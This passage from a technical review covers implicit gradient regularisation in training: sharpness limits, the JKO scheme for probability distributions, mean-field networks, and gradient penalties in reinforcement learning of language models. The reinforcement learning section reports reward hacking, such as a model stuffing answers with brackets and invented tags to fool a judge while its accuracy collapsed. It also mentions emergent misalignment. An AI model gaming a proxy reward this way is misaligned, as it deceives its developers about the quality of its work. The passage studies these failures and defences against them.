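The derivation keeps only the first three derivatives of the loss. In some networks the higher derivatives matter, so the flow predicts oscillations of the wrong size, and the error builds up over a long run. Cohen and colleagues found that this problem and large spikes were both more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error, but they do not have a satisfactory explanation.

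The flow also needs a smooth network. When the researchers gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, the flow became less accurate. They avoided batch normalisation in their residual network because it often made the higher derivatives matter. Computing a central flow takes a lot of computation, which limited them to small networks and datasets, and their method does not yet cover momentum or mini-batches.

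### The edge with mini-batches

With mini-batches, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/h. Schmid and Murray explain part of the difference by following the average and the spread of many runs that differ only in their random batches. The average run descends

E + ½tr(CH),

where C is the covariance matrix of the parameters across the runs and tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is again a penalty on curvature, with the spread of the runs in place of the oscillation.

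The spread grows if the curvature is too high. Suppose batch b has curvature S_b along the sharpest direction. A step on that batch multiplies a deviation from the average by 1 − hS_b, and its square by (1 − hS_b)². If the curvatures of single examples have mean S and variance κS², then batches of B examples have curvature variance κS²/B, and the average factor is

(1 − hS)² + h²κS²/B.

This is below 1 only if

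S < 2/(h(1 + κ/B)).

For instance, if κ is 4 and each batch has 16 examples, the limit falls from 2/h to 1.6/h. The limit falls because squaring gives more weight to batches with unusually high curvature. Schmid and Murray derive a further correction that depends on how the gradients of individual examples vary together with the third derivatives of their losses, but in the network they tested it changed the limit by less than 1%.

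Their equations also connect the two effects of a finite step, the limit on sharpness and the gradient penalty. With the full batch and a single unstable direction, the equations have a stationary point at S = 2/h. When the loss gradients are small enough, this point has the same σ² as the central flow, so the limit on sharpness follows from the equations and need not be assumed. If the spread is zero, the equations yield the penalty (h/4)‖∇E‖² to first order in h. The stochastic differential equations often used to model mini-batch training have no instability at 2/h, which may explain why simulations of them do not stabilise where real training does.

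Schmid and Murray tested their theory on small networks, including a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They trained 256 copies from the same starting point for 200 steps. At low and moderate noise, the theory predicted the total variance of the parameters to within 10%. At high noise it failed, as a few copies moved very far from the rest.

The threshold formula is also a limited guide to any single run, because rare large deviations can make the average squared deviation grow without bound even while a typical run stays close to the valley floor. According to Schmid and Murray, typical runs may remain bounded up to a second threshold, about as far above 2/h as the first lies below it. Where a run settles between the two is still unknown.

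Another 2026 analysis, by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, keeps the threshold at 2/h and derives a formula for how far below it gradient noise holds the sharpness. Schmid and Murray consider this formula incomplete because it uses only the sharpest direction, whereas in their account the distance depends on the spread of the parameters in all directions. Cohen and colleagues doubt that mini-batch training oscillates around a single smooth path. They suggest that a flow might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it cannot predict the parameters.

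Even with the full batch, the sharpness does not always hover at 2/h. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study training in which each step first changes every input slightly to make the loss as large as it can, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. With several architectures, datasets and ways of altering the inputs, the sharpness first rose, as usual, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below 2/h.

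Feng and Paudice measured the sharpness with the altered inputs held fixed, because differentiating through the alteration would take too much computation. In training, the inputs change whenever the parameters do, so this measure leaves out part of the curvature that affects stability, and 2/h may not be the right threshold for it. The sharpness also ended well below 2/h in a simple two-player model they analysed.

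## Gradient flows on probability distributions, where the sign can reverse

In plain gradient descent, the implicit penalty on large gradients has a plus sign because each step uses the gradient at its starting point. If each step instead uses the gradient at its end point, the same penalty appears with a minus sign. Developers rarely train networks this way, but mathematicians use such a method to study how probability distributions evolve. A wide network can also be viewed as a distribution of neurons, which raises the question of whether the minus sign applies to training.

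### Steepest descent for a distribution

A probability distribution is like a pile of sand with total mass one, and the Wasserstein distance W between two piles measures how far the grains must move to reshape one into the other. W² is the smallest possible average of the squared distances they travel. For two Gaussians on a line with the same centre and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best way to move the mass is to stretch one evenly into the other, which gives W = |s₁ − s₂|.

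A functional J assigns a number to a distribution ρ, as a loss does to a setting of the parameters. Its first variation φ is the equivalent of a derivative, where φ(x) is the rate at which J changes as we add mass at x. For a given amount of transport, J falls fastest if the mass at each point x moves with velocity −∇φ(x). This motion is the Wasserstein gradient flow of J.

Take J = ∫ρ log ρ, which is low when the mass is spread out. (Mathematicians in this field call it the entropy, although it is the negative of the usual one.) Its first variation is log ρ + 1, so the mass moves with velocity −∇log ρ, from dense regions to sparse ones. The density then obeys

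∂ρ/∂t = Δρ,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. This is the heat equation. It turns a Gaussian on a line into a wider Gaussian whose variance grows at a constant rate of 2.

### The JKO scheme

The simplest explicit step adds h times the current rate of change to the density, which gives ρ + hΔρ. For a Gaussian of variance v, this multiplies the density at the centre by 1 − h/v. If v is 0.05 and h is 0.1, the factor is −1. The result still integrates to one, but it is negative at the centre, so it is not a probability density. *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme* (Halmos and Hanin, 2025) lists this among the reasons to use an implicit method.

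In ordinary space, implicit Euler looks for a point x that satisfies x = xₖ − h∇E(x). A point that minimises

E(x) + ‖x − xₖ‖²/(2h)

satisfies this equation, because the gradient of the sum is zero there. In 1998, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto carried the idea over to distributions. Each step of their method, the JKO scheme, chooses the ρ that minimises

J(ρ) + W²(ρ, ρₖ)/(2h).

J never rises, because keeping ρₖ is always an option. If J is strongly convex along the shortest paths between distributions, the scheme converges to the minimum at any step size, unlike gradient descent. But every step requires minimising over all possible distributions, and exact solutions exist only in special cases.

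### Why the penalty changes sign

With f = −∇E, implicit Euler's first correction of +½f′f gives the modified loss

E − (h/4)‖∇E‖².

On the way down a valley wall, the slope at the end of a step is gentler than at the start, so implicit steps are shorter than explicit ones. On E = ½Sx², an implicit step divides x by 1 + hS. The decay exponent per step is therefore

ln(1 + hS) = hS − (hS)²/2 + …,

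and the modified loss reproduces the first two terms.

The change of sign can affect which minimum a run reaches. In the curved valley ab = 0.6, an explicit step multiplies the imbalance b² − a² by 1 − h²r², where r is the residual at the start of the step. An implicit step divides the imbalance by 1 − h²r², where r is now the residual at the end of the step. As long as h|r| is below 1, implicit steps make the imbalance grow, so the run ends at a sharper minimum than gradient flow would reach.

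Halmos and Hanin prove the corresponding result for distributions. Under the conditions discussed below, the JKO scheme follows the Wasserstein gradient flow of

Jʰ = J − (h/4) ∫ ‖∇φ‖² ρ dx.

The integral, called the squared metric slope, is the average squared speed of the mass under the flow of J. It is also the rate at which J falls along that flow. Over a fixed time, the scheme stays within order h² of the flow of Jʰ, but only within order h of the flow of J.

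The subtracted term depends on the functional:

| Functional J | Term that the JKO scheme subtracts |
|---|---|
| Potential energy, ∫Eρ | h/4 times the average of ‖∇E‖² |
| Entropy, ∫ρ log ρ | h/4 times the average of ‖∇log ρ‖², the Fisher information |
| KL divergence from a target π, ∫ρ log(ρ/π) | h/4 times the average of ‖∇log ρ − ∇log π‖², the Fisher divergence |

For a potential energy, the grains do not affect one another, so each follows ordinary implicit Euler on E. The KL divergence measures how far ρ is from π and is zero only when they are equal. The term subtracted from it is also zero then, so π remains a resting point. The KL divergence has only one minimum, so the step size can change the path to it but not which minimum is reached.

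If J is the sum of a potential energy and the entropy, the squared slope contains a cross term. After integration by parts, this term adds h/2 times the average of ΔE to Jʰ. Since ΔE is the trace of the Hessian of E, this part of the correction penalises curvature, even though the correction as a whole rewards steep slopes.

### A spreading Gaussian

The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation s is −log s plus a constant. From s = 1, a JKO step on the entropy gives another Gaussian, the one that minimises

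−log s + (s − 1)²/(2h).

Setting the derivative to zero gives s(s − 1) = h, so s = (1 + √(1 + 4h))/2. With h = 0.1, s is 1.0916 and the variance is 1.1916.

The Fisher information of a Gaussian is 1/v. Subtracting h/4 times this from the entropy changes the growth rate of the variance from 2 to 2 − h/v. (One formula in Halmos and Hanin's paper halves this correction, which would give a final variance of 1.1954 instead of 1.1908.)

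| Variance after time h, starting from 1 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat equation | 1.2000 | 1.1000 |
| One JKO step | 1.1916 | 1.0977 |
| Modified flow, minus sign | 1.1908 | 1.0976 |

Halving h shrinks the gap between the JKO step and the heat equation by a factor of 3.7, and the gap between the JKO step and the modified flow by a factor of 7. As h gets smaller, these factors approach 4 and 8, as they do for gradient descent.

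Halmos and Hanin ran a similar check in three dimensions, on Gaussians in a quadratic bowl, where an exact formula for the JKO step is known. The theory predicts that the modified flow's error should shrink with one more power of h than the original flow's. They measured a difference in the exponent of 0.996 for the mean, 0.995 for the covariance and 0.925 for the Wasserstein distance.

### A modified flow that may not exist

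The modified flow fails for a narrow Gaussian. Under it, the variance v grows at rate 2 − h/v, which is zero at v = h/2 and negative below that. With h = 0.1 and a starting variance of 0.04, the modified flow collapses the Gaussian to a single point within about a fifth of a step. Over one full step, the heat equation widens the variance to 0.24 and a JKO step widens it to 0.186. The false resting point at v = h/2 comes from truncating the series, as in the earlier examples.

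Small ripples expose a more serious problem. Suppose the mass is spread evenly around a circle, apart from a slight ripple of wavelength 2π/k. The curvature of the entropy in the direction of this ripple is k², so hk² takes the place of hS. In the time of one step, the height of the ripple is multiplied by:

| hk² | Heat equation | JKO step | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
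| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 54.6 |

The JKO scheme shrinks every ripple, but the modified flow amplifies those with k² above 2/h. With h = 0.1, these are the ripples with wavelengths below about 1.4.

For an ordinary smooth loss, the curvature has an upper limit in any bounded region, so a small enough h makes hS small in every direction. The entropy's curvature has no such limit, because ripples in the density can be arbitrarily short. The modified flow therefore amplifies some ripples at any step size, and the shortest grow fastest. An arbitrarily small change to the starting density can then have an arbitrarily large effect a moment later, which makes the problem ill-posed. The Gaussian example avoids this only because its density stays Gaussian and never develops ripples.

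Halmos and Hanin do not settle which functionals and step sizes make the modified flow well-posed. They assume in their proof that this flow is as smooth as the original one and that nearby distributions separate at a limited rate. For the entropy, the ripples violate the second assumption, so the modified energy is safer to use as a description of smooth densities than as an objective for arbitrary ones.

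The theorem also requires the density to stay above some positive constant everywhere. No probability density on an infinite line can do this, because its total mass would be infinite, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover even the Gaussian example. The exact formulas show that the correction is still right in that case.

### Explicit steps that move the mass

An explicit step can avoid negative densities by moving the mass itself, with each grain at x going in a straight line to x − h∇φ(x). For the entropy, starting from a Gaussian of variance 1, this step multiplies every position by 1 + h, so with h = 0.1 the variance becomes 1.2100. The flow with the plus sign predicts 1.2091. The sign therefore depends on the kind of step, not on the move from points to distributions.

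But Xu and Li (2025) show in *Forward Euler for Wasserstein Gradient Flows* that these explicit steps can fail at every step size. In one example, J is the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. Between −1 and 1, the starting density has the same shape as the target but contains 58.5% of the mass, compared with 68.3% for the target. Outside this interval, the density falls off exponentially.

The true flow would carry mass inwards until the two distributions matched. In the explicit scheme, the mass between −1 and 1 never moves, because the ratio of ρ to π is constant there and its slope is zero. The mass outside moves but never enters the interval, so the KL divergence stays above 0.019. In Xu and Li's simulations, the divergence fell slightly at first and then grew, and its curve was nearly the same at different small step sizes.

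The steps fail because they destroy smoothness. The new density depends on second derivatives of the old one, so each step leaves the density with two fewer derivatives, whereas the true flow smooths it immediately. In this example the density has a jump after one step, but the formula for the velocity still gives a finite value on either side of the jump, so a program would continue without warning. Xu and Li blur the density slightly inside the logarithm, which restores convergence on a bounded region.

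In another of Halmos and Hanin's examples, the target has a quartic potential and the starting density is a standard Gaussian. One explicit step sends x to x − hx³. This map folds the line over itself and makes the new density infinite at the folds. When they take the step on J − (η/4) times the squared slope, the folds disappear if η is at least 0.3h. Their calculation leaves out part of the correction, but the full version gives nearly the same threshold for small h. Subtracting a penalty helps because an explicit step already adds one. With η = h the two cancel to first order, and the steps follow the original flow more closely.

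### A wide network as a distribution of neurons

Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider a network with one hidden layer of M neurons, whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions. Let zᵢ stand for all the weights of neuron i. With squared error, the loss has the form

E = C − (1/M) Σᵢ F(zᵢ) + (1/2M²) Σᵢⱼ K(zᵢ, zⱼ).

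F measures how well a neuron's contribution matches the target outputs, and K measures how much the contributions of two neurons overlap. Swapping two neurons doesn't change the loss, so the loss depends only on the distribution ρ of the neurons. It is a functional J(ρ), made up of a potential energy and an interaction energy. This is called the mean-field description of the network.

Gradient descent moves each neuron by an explicit step. The network's output is an average over M neurons, which makes each neuron's gradient smaller by a factor of M, so Gess and colleagues use a step size of Mh to compensate. Neuron i then moves by hV(zᵢ), where V = −∇φ is the velocity from the Wasserstein gradient flow.

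The usual full-batch penalty for a step size of Mh is (Mh/4)‖∇E‖². Neuron i contributes ‖V(zᵢ)‖²/M² to the squared gradient, so the penalty equals

(h/4) · (1/M) Σᵢ ‖V(zᵢ)‖².

This is h/4 times the squared metric slope, the same quantity as in Halmos and Hanin's theorem, but with a plus sign. The formula holds for any number of neurons. Describing a network as a distribution therefore doesn't reverse the sign of its implicit penalty.

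Gess and colleagues extend the modified equation for sampling with replacement to such networks, again with an error of order h². The penalty keeps its plus sign. In addition to the neuron's own penalty, the equation has a term for the movement of the other neurons. (As printed, this term contains the neuron's own velocity, but expanding the step directly gives the velocities of the others. With that change, the deterministic part is the gradient flow of J plus h/4 times the squared slope.)

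Their proof requires each neuron's contribution to have six bounded derivatives, which rules out ReLU. This requirement also rules out a smooth neuron with an unrestricted outgoing weight, because the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights grow in proportion to that weight.

This equation holds for a network of any width if it starts from the actual neurons. Width matters only if we replace them with a smooth density. To keep the extra error at order h², the proof then requires at least on the order of h⁻⁸ neurons when each has up to three parameters, and h⁻²ᵈ when each has d ≥ 5 parameters. At h = 0.1 and d = 10, that is on the order of 10²⁰ neurons. The requirement is so large because a random sample represents a distribution poorly in many dimensions. It is only a sufficient condition, and much smaller networks may behave well in practice.

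### Noise in place of entropy

The network's loss contains no entropy, so the entropy and KL terms of the JKO scheme have no counterpart in ordinary training. For the same reason, the failure Xu and Li describe, which comes from the slope of log ρ, does not arise.

Mini-batch noise does not supply the missing entropy. Each batch updates all the neurons at once, so two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. The noise therefore moves the distribution around at random rather than spreading it out as the heat equation does. *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2022) adds this random movement to the mean-field equation and proves that the resulting equation approximates stochastic gradient descent to higher order than the deterministic version.

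Entropy does appear in noisy gradient descent, where the program adds independent Gaussian noise to every neuron at every step. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) explains that this is the discrete-time version of mean-field Langevin dynamics, which lowers the loss plus a multiple of the entropy. Developers put the entropy into the training specification by choosing how much noise to add.

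Even here, the steps differ from those of the JKO scheme. *Tuning-Free Sampling via Optimization on the Space of Probability Measures* (2025) classes the method as a "forward-flow" discretisation, which takes an explicit step on the loss and then follows the entropy's flow exactly. For example, when h = 0.1, adding noise of variance 2h raises a Gaussian's variance from 1 to exactly 1.2, as the heat equation does. The entropy step alone therefore introduces no step-size correction of either sign.

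Combining the two parts does create an error, and it moves the end point. Take the potential E = x²/2 plus the entropy, for which the best distribution is a Gaussian of variance 1. A noisy gradient step changes the variance from v to

(1 − h)²v + 2h.

With h = 0.1, the noisy method's variance settles at 1.053 instead of 1. Both the JKO scheme and the explicit steps that move the mass would stay at exactly 1, because the slope of J is zero there. For a potential with curvature S, the noisy method multiplies the correct variance by 1/(1 − hS/2). The excess is largest in sharp directions and grows without bound as hS approaches 2, the stability limit of gradient descent.

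Several papers bound the errors of noisy gradient descent on wide networks. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves convergence up to an error that shrinks with the step size. It also notes that an earlier bound on the error from finite width grows exponentially with training time. *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda, 2023) removes that growth and covers finite width, finite steps and stochastic gradients together. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (2024) tightens the finite-width part of the bound.

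These forward error results bound how far noisy gradient descent can end up from the intended solution, but they don't identify a modified functional that it follows more closely. They cover long training runs, whereas the theorems of Halmos and Hanin and of Gess and colleagues apply only over a fixed time, with constants that can grow quickly as that time increases. The long-run bounds don't transfer to ordinary training because they rely on the added noise to make the distribution settle.

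### When a program does take implicit steps

The minus sign would matter for a program that solves the JKO minimisation at each step. In *Neural Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Discrepancies with Riesz Kernels*, Altekrüger, Hertrich and Steidl approximate such steps with neural networks. Their functionals use a non-smooth kernel to measure the discrepancy between two distributions, and the flows can turn mass concentrated at a point into a smooth density, or the reverse. Halmos and Hanin's theorem assumes smooth, positive densities throughout, so it does not cover these flows.

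In the approximation, the distribution moves by an implicit step, but finding that step means training a network. If plain gradient descent does this training, the network's parameters follow a modified loss with the plus sign, even while the distribution the network represents follows the JKO scheme.

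## Reinforcement learning of language models on an imperfect reward

In 2026, researchers proposed penalising large gradients to remedy a common failure in training language models. They added most of the penalty deliberately, but credited some of the benefit to the implicit penalty from finite steps.

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want helpful or correct answers, but they often cannot measure helpfulness or correctness directly, so they use a proxy reward. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It may come from a fixed rule, such as checking the final number in a sum, or from another language model acting as a judge.

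Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits errors in the proxy reward, so that the reward rises while the quality developers care about stalls or falls. In one experiment below, a model raised its score by filling its answers with brackets and invented tags, which confused the judge. This can happen even if the model does not have a high score as its goal, because the updates reinforce whatever scored well.

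The usual protection against an imperfect reward is to subtract from it λ times the KL divergence between the current language model and the starting model. The reward model learned from the starting model's answers, so it should be most reliable for similar ones. But the KL penalty also limits how much the language model can learn, and some developers have dropped it for rule-based rewards.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead try to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate. In the notation used so far, the loss E is minus the average proxy reward, so a maximum of the reward is a minimum of E.

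### From small gradients to an accurate reward

The argument starts from the familiar idea that penalising ‖∇E‖² leads to flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters reduce the reward only slightly. As in the earlier cases, the penalty can do this only by changing the path that training takes.

The next link goes from parameters to answers. Suppose that answers are points in a continuous space, and that the model draws them from a Gaussian of fixed width around a mean answer. A small change to the parameters shifts the mean. If no such change costs much reward, then no small shift of the answers does either. For a smooth proxy reward, this limits how steep the reward can be near the mean, so two similar answers rarely get very different scores. (The paper's bound uses the direction in which the parameters move the answers most. To cover shifts in every direction, it should use the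 one in which they move the answers least.)

The last link concerns accuracy. Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than d. If the proxy scores of a similar pair differ by more than some larger number K, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. When a fraction P of all pairs is like this, the proxy's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

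2(σ(K) − σ(d))²P.

For example, with d = 0.5, K = 3 and one pair in ten, the excess is at least 0.022, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

By this inequality, sharp differences between similar answers prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong, because it could give the same undeserved high score to many similar bad answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty might then favour a flat but wrong maximum and even cause reward hacking, while a small gradient norm would falsely reassure anyone monitoring it. They did not see this in their experiments.

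Language models also fail to meet the assumptions. They sample from a discrete set of tokens rather than from a Gaussian, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. The true reward need not be smooth, since changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations to measure distance by meaning, but they concede that in mathematics the true reward might still change abruptly. The support for their method is therefore mainly experimental.

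### Resetting the reference model

The first experiments used the task of summarising Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the data for training a smaller reward model, the proxy, and scored the final summaries, so the researchers could measure exactly how accurate the proxy was.

Reference resets replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model at regular intervals, here usually every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the large reward model scored higher than a reference summary.

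| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit gradient regularisation. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell again once the reward levelled off. Sharpness and the proxy's error fell along with the gradient norm, so the next stage of training began with a more accurate proxy.

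A simpler explanation would be that resets weaken the KL penalty. With a fixed reference π₀, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀e^(R/λ). If training reaches this optimum before each reset, then after k stages the exponent is kR/λ, the same as for a single stage with λ/k. The researchers tested this by comparing resets at λ = 0.3 with a fixed reference at λ = 0.06. After enough resets, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher score from the large reward model. Gradually lowering λ during training also helped, but less than resets did.

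Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced different models, so the training path matters. But the experiment doesn't show that the step size caused the difference. Gradients shrink as any run approaches a maximum, even under a gradient flow. Resets also hold the model close to the good region it has just found, which is the paper's explanation for why gradually lowering λ worked less well. To test whether the implicit penalty caused the benefit, one could halve the step size and double the number of steps between resets. If it did, the benefit should shrink.

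### Adding the penalty explicitly

The explicit version needs the vector H∇E. The program estimates it by taking a small trial step up the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes:

H∇E ≈ (∇E(θ + a∇E) − ∇E(θ))/a, with a = 0.001.

Ackermann and colleagues tried this on AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later compared the answers with reference answers. On GSM8K, a small language model was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5, and the researchers separately checked how many answers were right.

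| | AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B model | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Reference resets | 49.2 | not reported |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2 | 67.8 |

GSM8K provides the stronger evidence because its answers can be checked independently. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell almost to zero. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano provided both the preferences and the final evaluation, so the win rate measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

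The gains varied more in other experiments. The researchers repeated the AlpacaFarm pipeline three times at 1.5B, each time with a reward model of different accuracy. The gradient penalty did best with the two less accurate reward models, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one (42.4% against 40.2%). When a rule checked the GSM8K answers, the 1.5B model reached 72.9% with no penalty and 75.7% with the gradient penalty. A smaller gain makes sense here because an exact rule leaves the model less to exploit.

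In a more direct test of the proposed mechanism, on the summarisation task, stronger gradient penalties made the proxy more accurate on the answers the model was producing, sometimes more accurate than at the start of training. However, the versions of the method closest to the theory did worse. For speed, the program reuses the same answers after the trial step, and it leaves the input and output layers out of that step. The best win rate was 58.4% with these shortcuts, 53.0% with fresh answers and 53.6% with all layers included. These were single runs, and fresh answers add noise, but the results leave some doubt about whether the penalty works for the reason given.

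### Comparing the penalty with the step size

The paper writes its update as

θ → θ − h(∇E + (γ/2)H∇E).

To first order, plain gradient descent with step size h follows a flow with velocity −(∇E + (h/2)H∇E). The coefficient γ therefore plays the same role as h. The program in the appendix adds γH∇E, twice the term in the equation, so its penalty matches the implicit penalty of plain gradient descent with step size 2γ.

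| | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Matching step size according to the program, 2γ | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Learning rate h | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Lower limit on Adam's average effective step | 0.27 | 0.19 |

On AlpacaFarm, γ is 600 times the learning rate, or 1,200 times if we go by the program. Under plain gradient descent, the step size would account for a negligible fraction of the total penalty.

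But the researchers used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by √ν, so h is not the effective step size. They clipped the whole gradient to a length of at most 1, so with three billion parameters its typical component is at most 0.000018. Dividing h by this number gives an effective step of at least 0.27 (the last row of the table), which is at least 45 times the matching step size in the second row.

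The effective step may be much larger. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most effective steps were between 1 and 10 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks at a learning rate of 0.000001. With similar gradients, a learning rate of 0.000005 would put most steps between 5 and 50, but this is only a rough indication because the model and task were different.

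Even when the effective step is large, the implicit term may not act like the explicit penalty. At the settings used here (β = 0.9, ρ = 0.999), Adam's full-batch correction favours large gradients, whereas the explicit penalty discourages them. That result assumes that gradients change slowly, which may be false in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the current gradient was almost orthogonal to the running average, with a cosine of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. If steady sampling noise dominates ν, the denominator barely changes with the true gradient, and the correction might then resemble that of momentum, which penalises large gradients. We therefore don't know the size or the sign of the implicit term in these runs.

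Ackermann and colleagues also varied the learning rate h on AlpacaFarm, once with the KL penalty and once with the gradient penalty. This shows how sensitive each method is to h, but it doesn't isolate the implicit effect, because a larger h also moves the parameters further, amplifies noise and brings training closer to instability. The main AlpacaFarm comparison has a related weakness, because the tuned learning rate was 0.000005 for the runs with the gradient penalty and 0.000003 for the others.

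The explicit penalty also lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable, which may help for a reason unrelated to flat maxima. If every parameter had an effective step of 0.27, training with Adam's momentum on a quadratic loss would be stable up to a curvature of about 139, and the AlpacaFarm penalty would reduce this limit to about 105. With an effective step of 5, the limit would fall only from 7.6 to 7.4. The effect on stability could therefore be considerable or negligible, depending on the effective step sizes, which nobody measured in these runs.

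Instability can ruin reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that AdamW lost nearly all its success at learning rates of 0.000005 and above. Instability does not fully explain the GSM8K result of 1.9%, because the judge's scores kept improving, so the run was still learning something. But the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, and the researchers tried only two learning rates without a penalty, 0.000003 and 0.000005. A run with a lower learning rate and no penalty would show whether smaller steps alone prevent the collapse.

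### Changing only the step size

Supervised fine-tuning allows cleaner comparisons, because the data do not depend on the model's own answers. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on the same conversations at a range of constant learning rates. At equal training loss, higher learning rates led to worse scores on six tests of general ability, and the models' internal representations had rotated further from their starting position.

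Rofin and colleagues traced this to individual updates. They moved the parameters gradually along each of the first 100 steps and measured the loss and the rotation. The loss fell more and more slowly along a step, while the rotation grew at a nearly constant rate. Longer steps therefore cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss. This is an effect of finite steps, but the explanation does not involve a penalty on the gradient.

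In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained small models, with six million parameters, on English text until each reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, again to the same loss. The models forgot less English when the learning rate was high in the first stage and low in the second. A high initial rate may help because it caps sharpness at a lower value.

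As Marek and colleagues lowered the learning rate for fine-tuning, the model forgot less, until the benefit levelled off. The number of steps needed then grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, as expected when training approaches a continuous flow. This is good evidence that the extra forgetting at high learning rates comes from departures from that flow. These departures include discretisation error and amplified mini-batch noise, which the experiment cannot separate because both fade as the learning rate falls. Mixing in text generated by the original model allowed fast fine-tuning at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

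Evidence about unsafe behaviour is weaker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless instructions for one epoch. With batches of 128, the rate of highly harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to 16.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002, and to 34.2% at 0.00005. *DataRx* (2026) also found greater damage to safety at a higher learning rate in three newer models, but the higher rate usually improved accuracy on the new task too. Neither paper compared models at equal loss, so the models trained with larger steps may have learned more from the new data.

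*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In most cases, the misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Different learning schedules did not lead to meaningfully different solutions, so the loss mattered far more in these experiments than the path training took to reduce it.

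### Changing the optimiser

Comparisons between optimisers vary more than the step size. Several recent comparisons involve Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the momentum so that the update is equally strong in every direction it covers.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch with each optimiser and then fine-tuned both versions with each optimiser. For a given performance on the new task, a model forgot least when the two stages used the same optimiser. The optimisers also left measurable differences inside the network, with sparser activations under AdamW. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) started every fine-tuning run from the same AdamW-trained model and compared the runs at equal loss on the new data. Forgetting again depended strongly on the optimiser.

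In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates, then varied the mixture again during fine-tuning. Using the same mixture in both stages reduced forgetting but did not improve average scores on six benchmarks. When they continued training on the original kind of data, a penalty for switching optimisers appeared at a fixed learning rate and vanished after they tuned the rate for each combination. A penalty measured at only one learning rate can therefore reflect poor tuning rather than a lasting effect of the optimiser.

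The pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to how well a model will fine-tune. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, ran nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 600 million parameters. Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data the AdamW models offered a better trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old text. On one mathematics dataset, the ranking reversed at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

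Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking at about 160 tokens per parameter, where their models pretrained with Muon scored higher on benchmarks after broad instruction training. The two results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues measured losses after fine-tuning on one dataset at a time. But together they make it hard to claim that either optimiser generally produces the better model.

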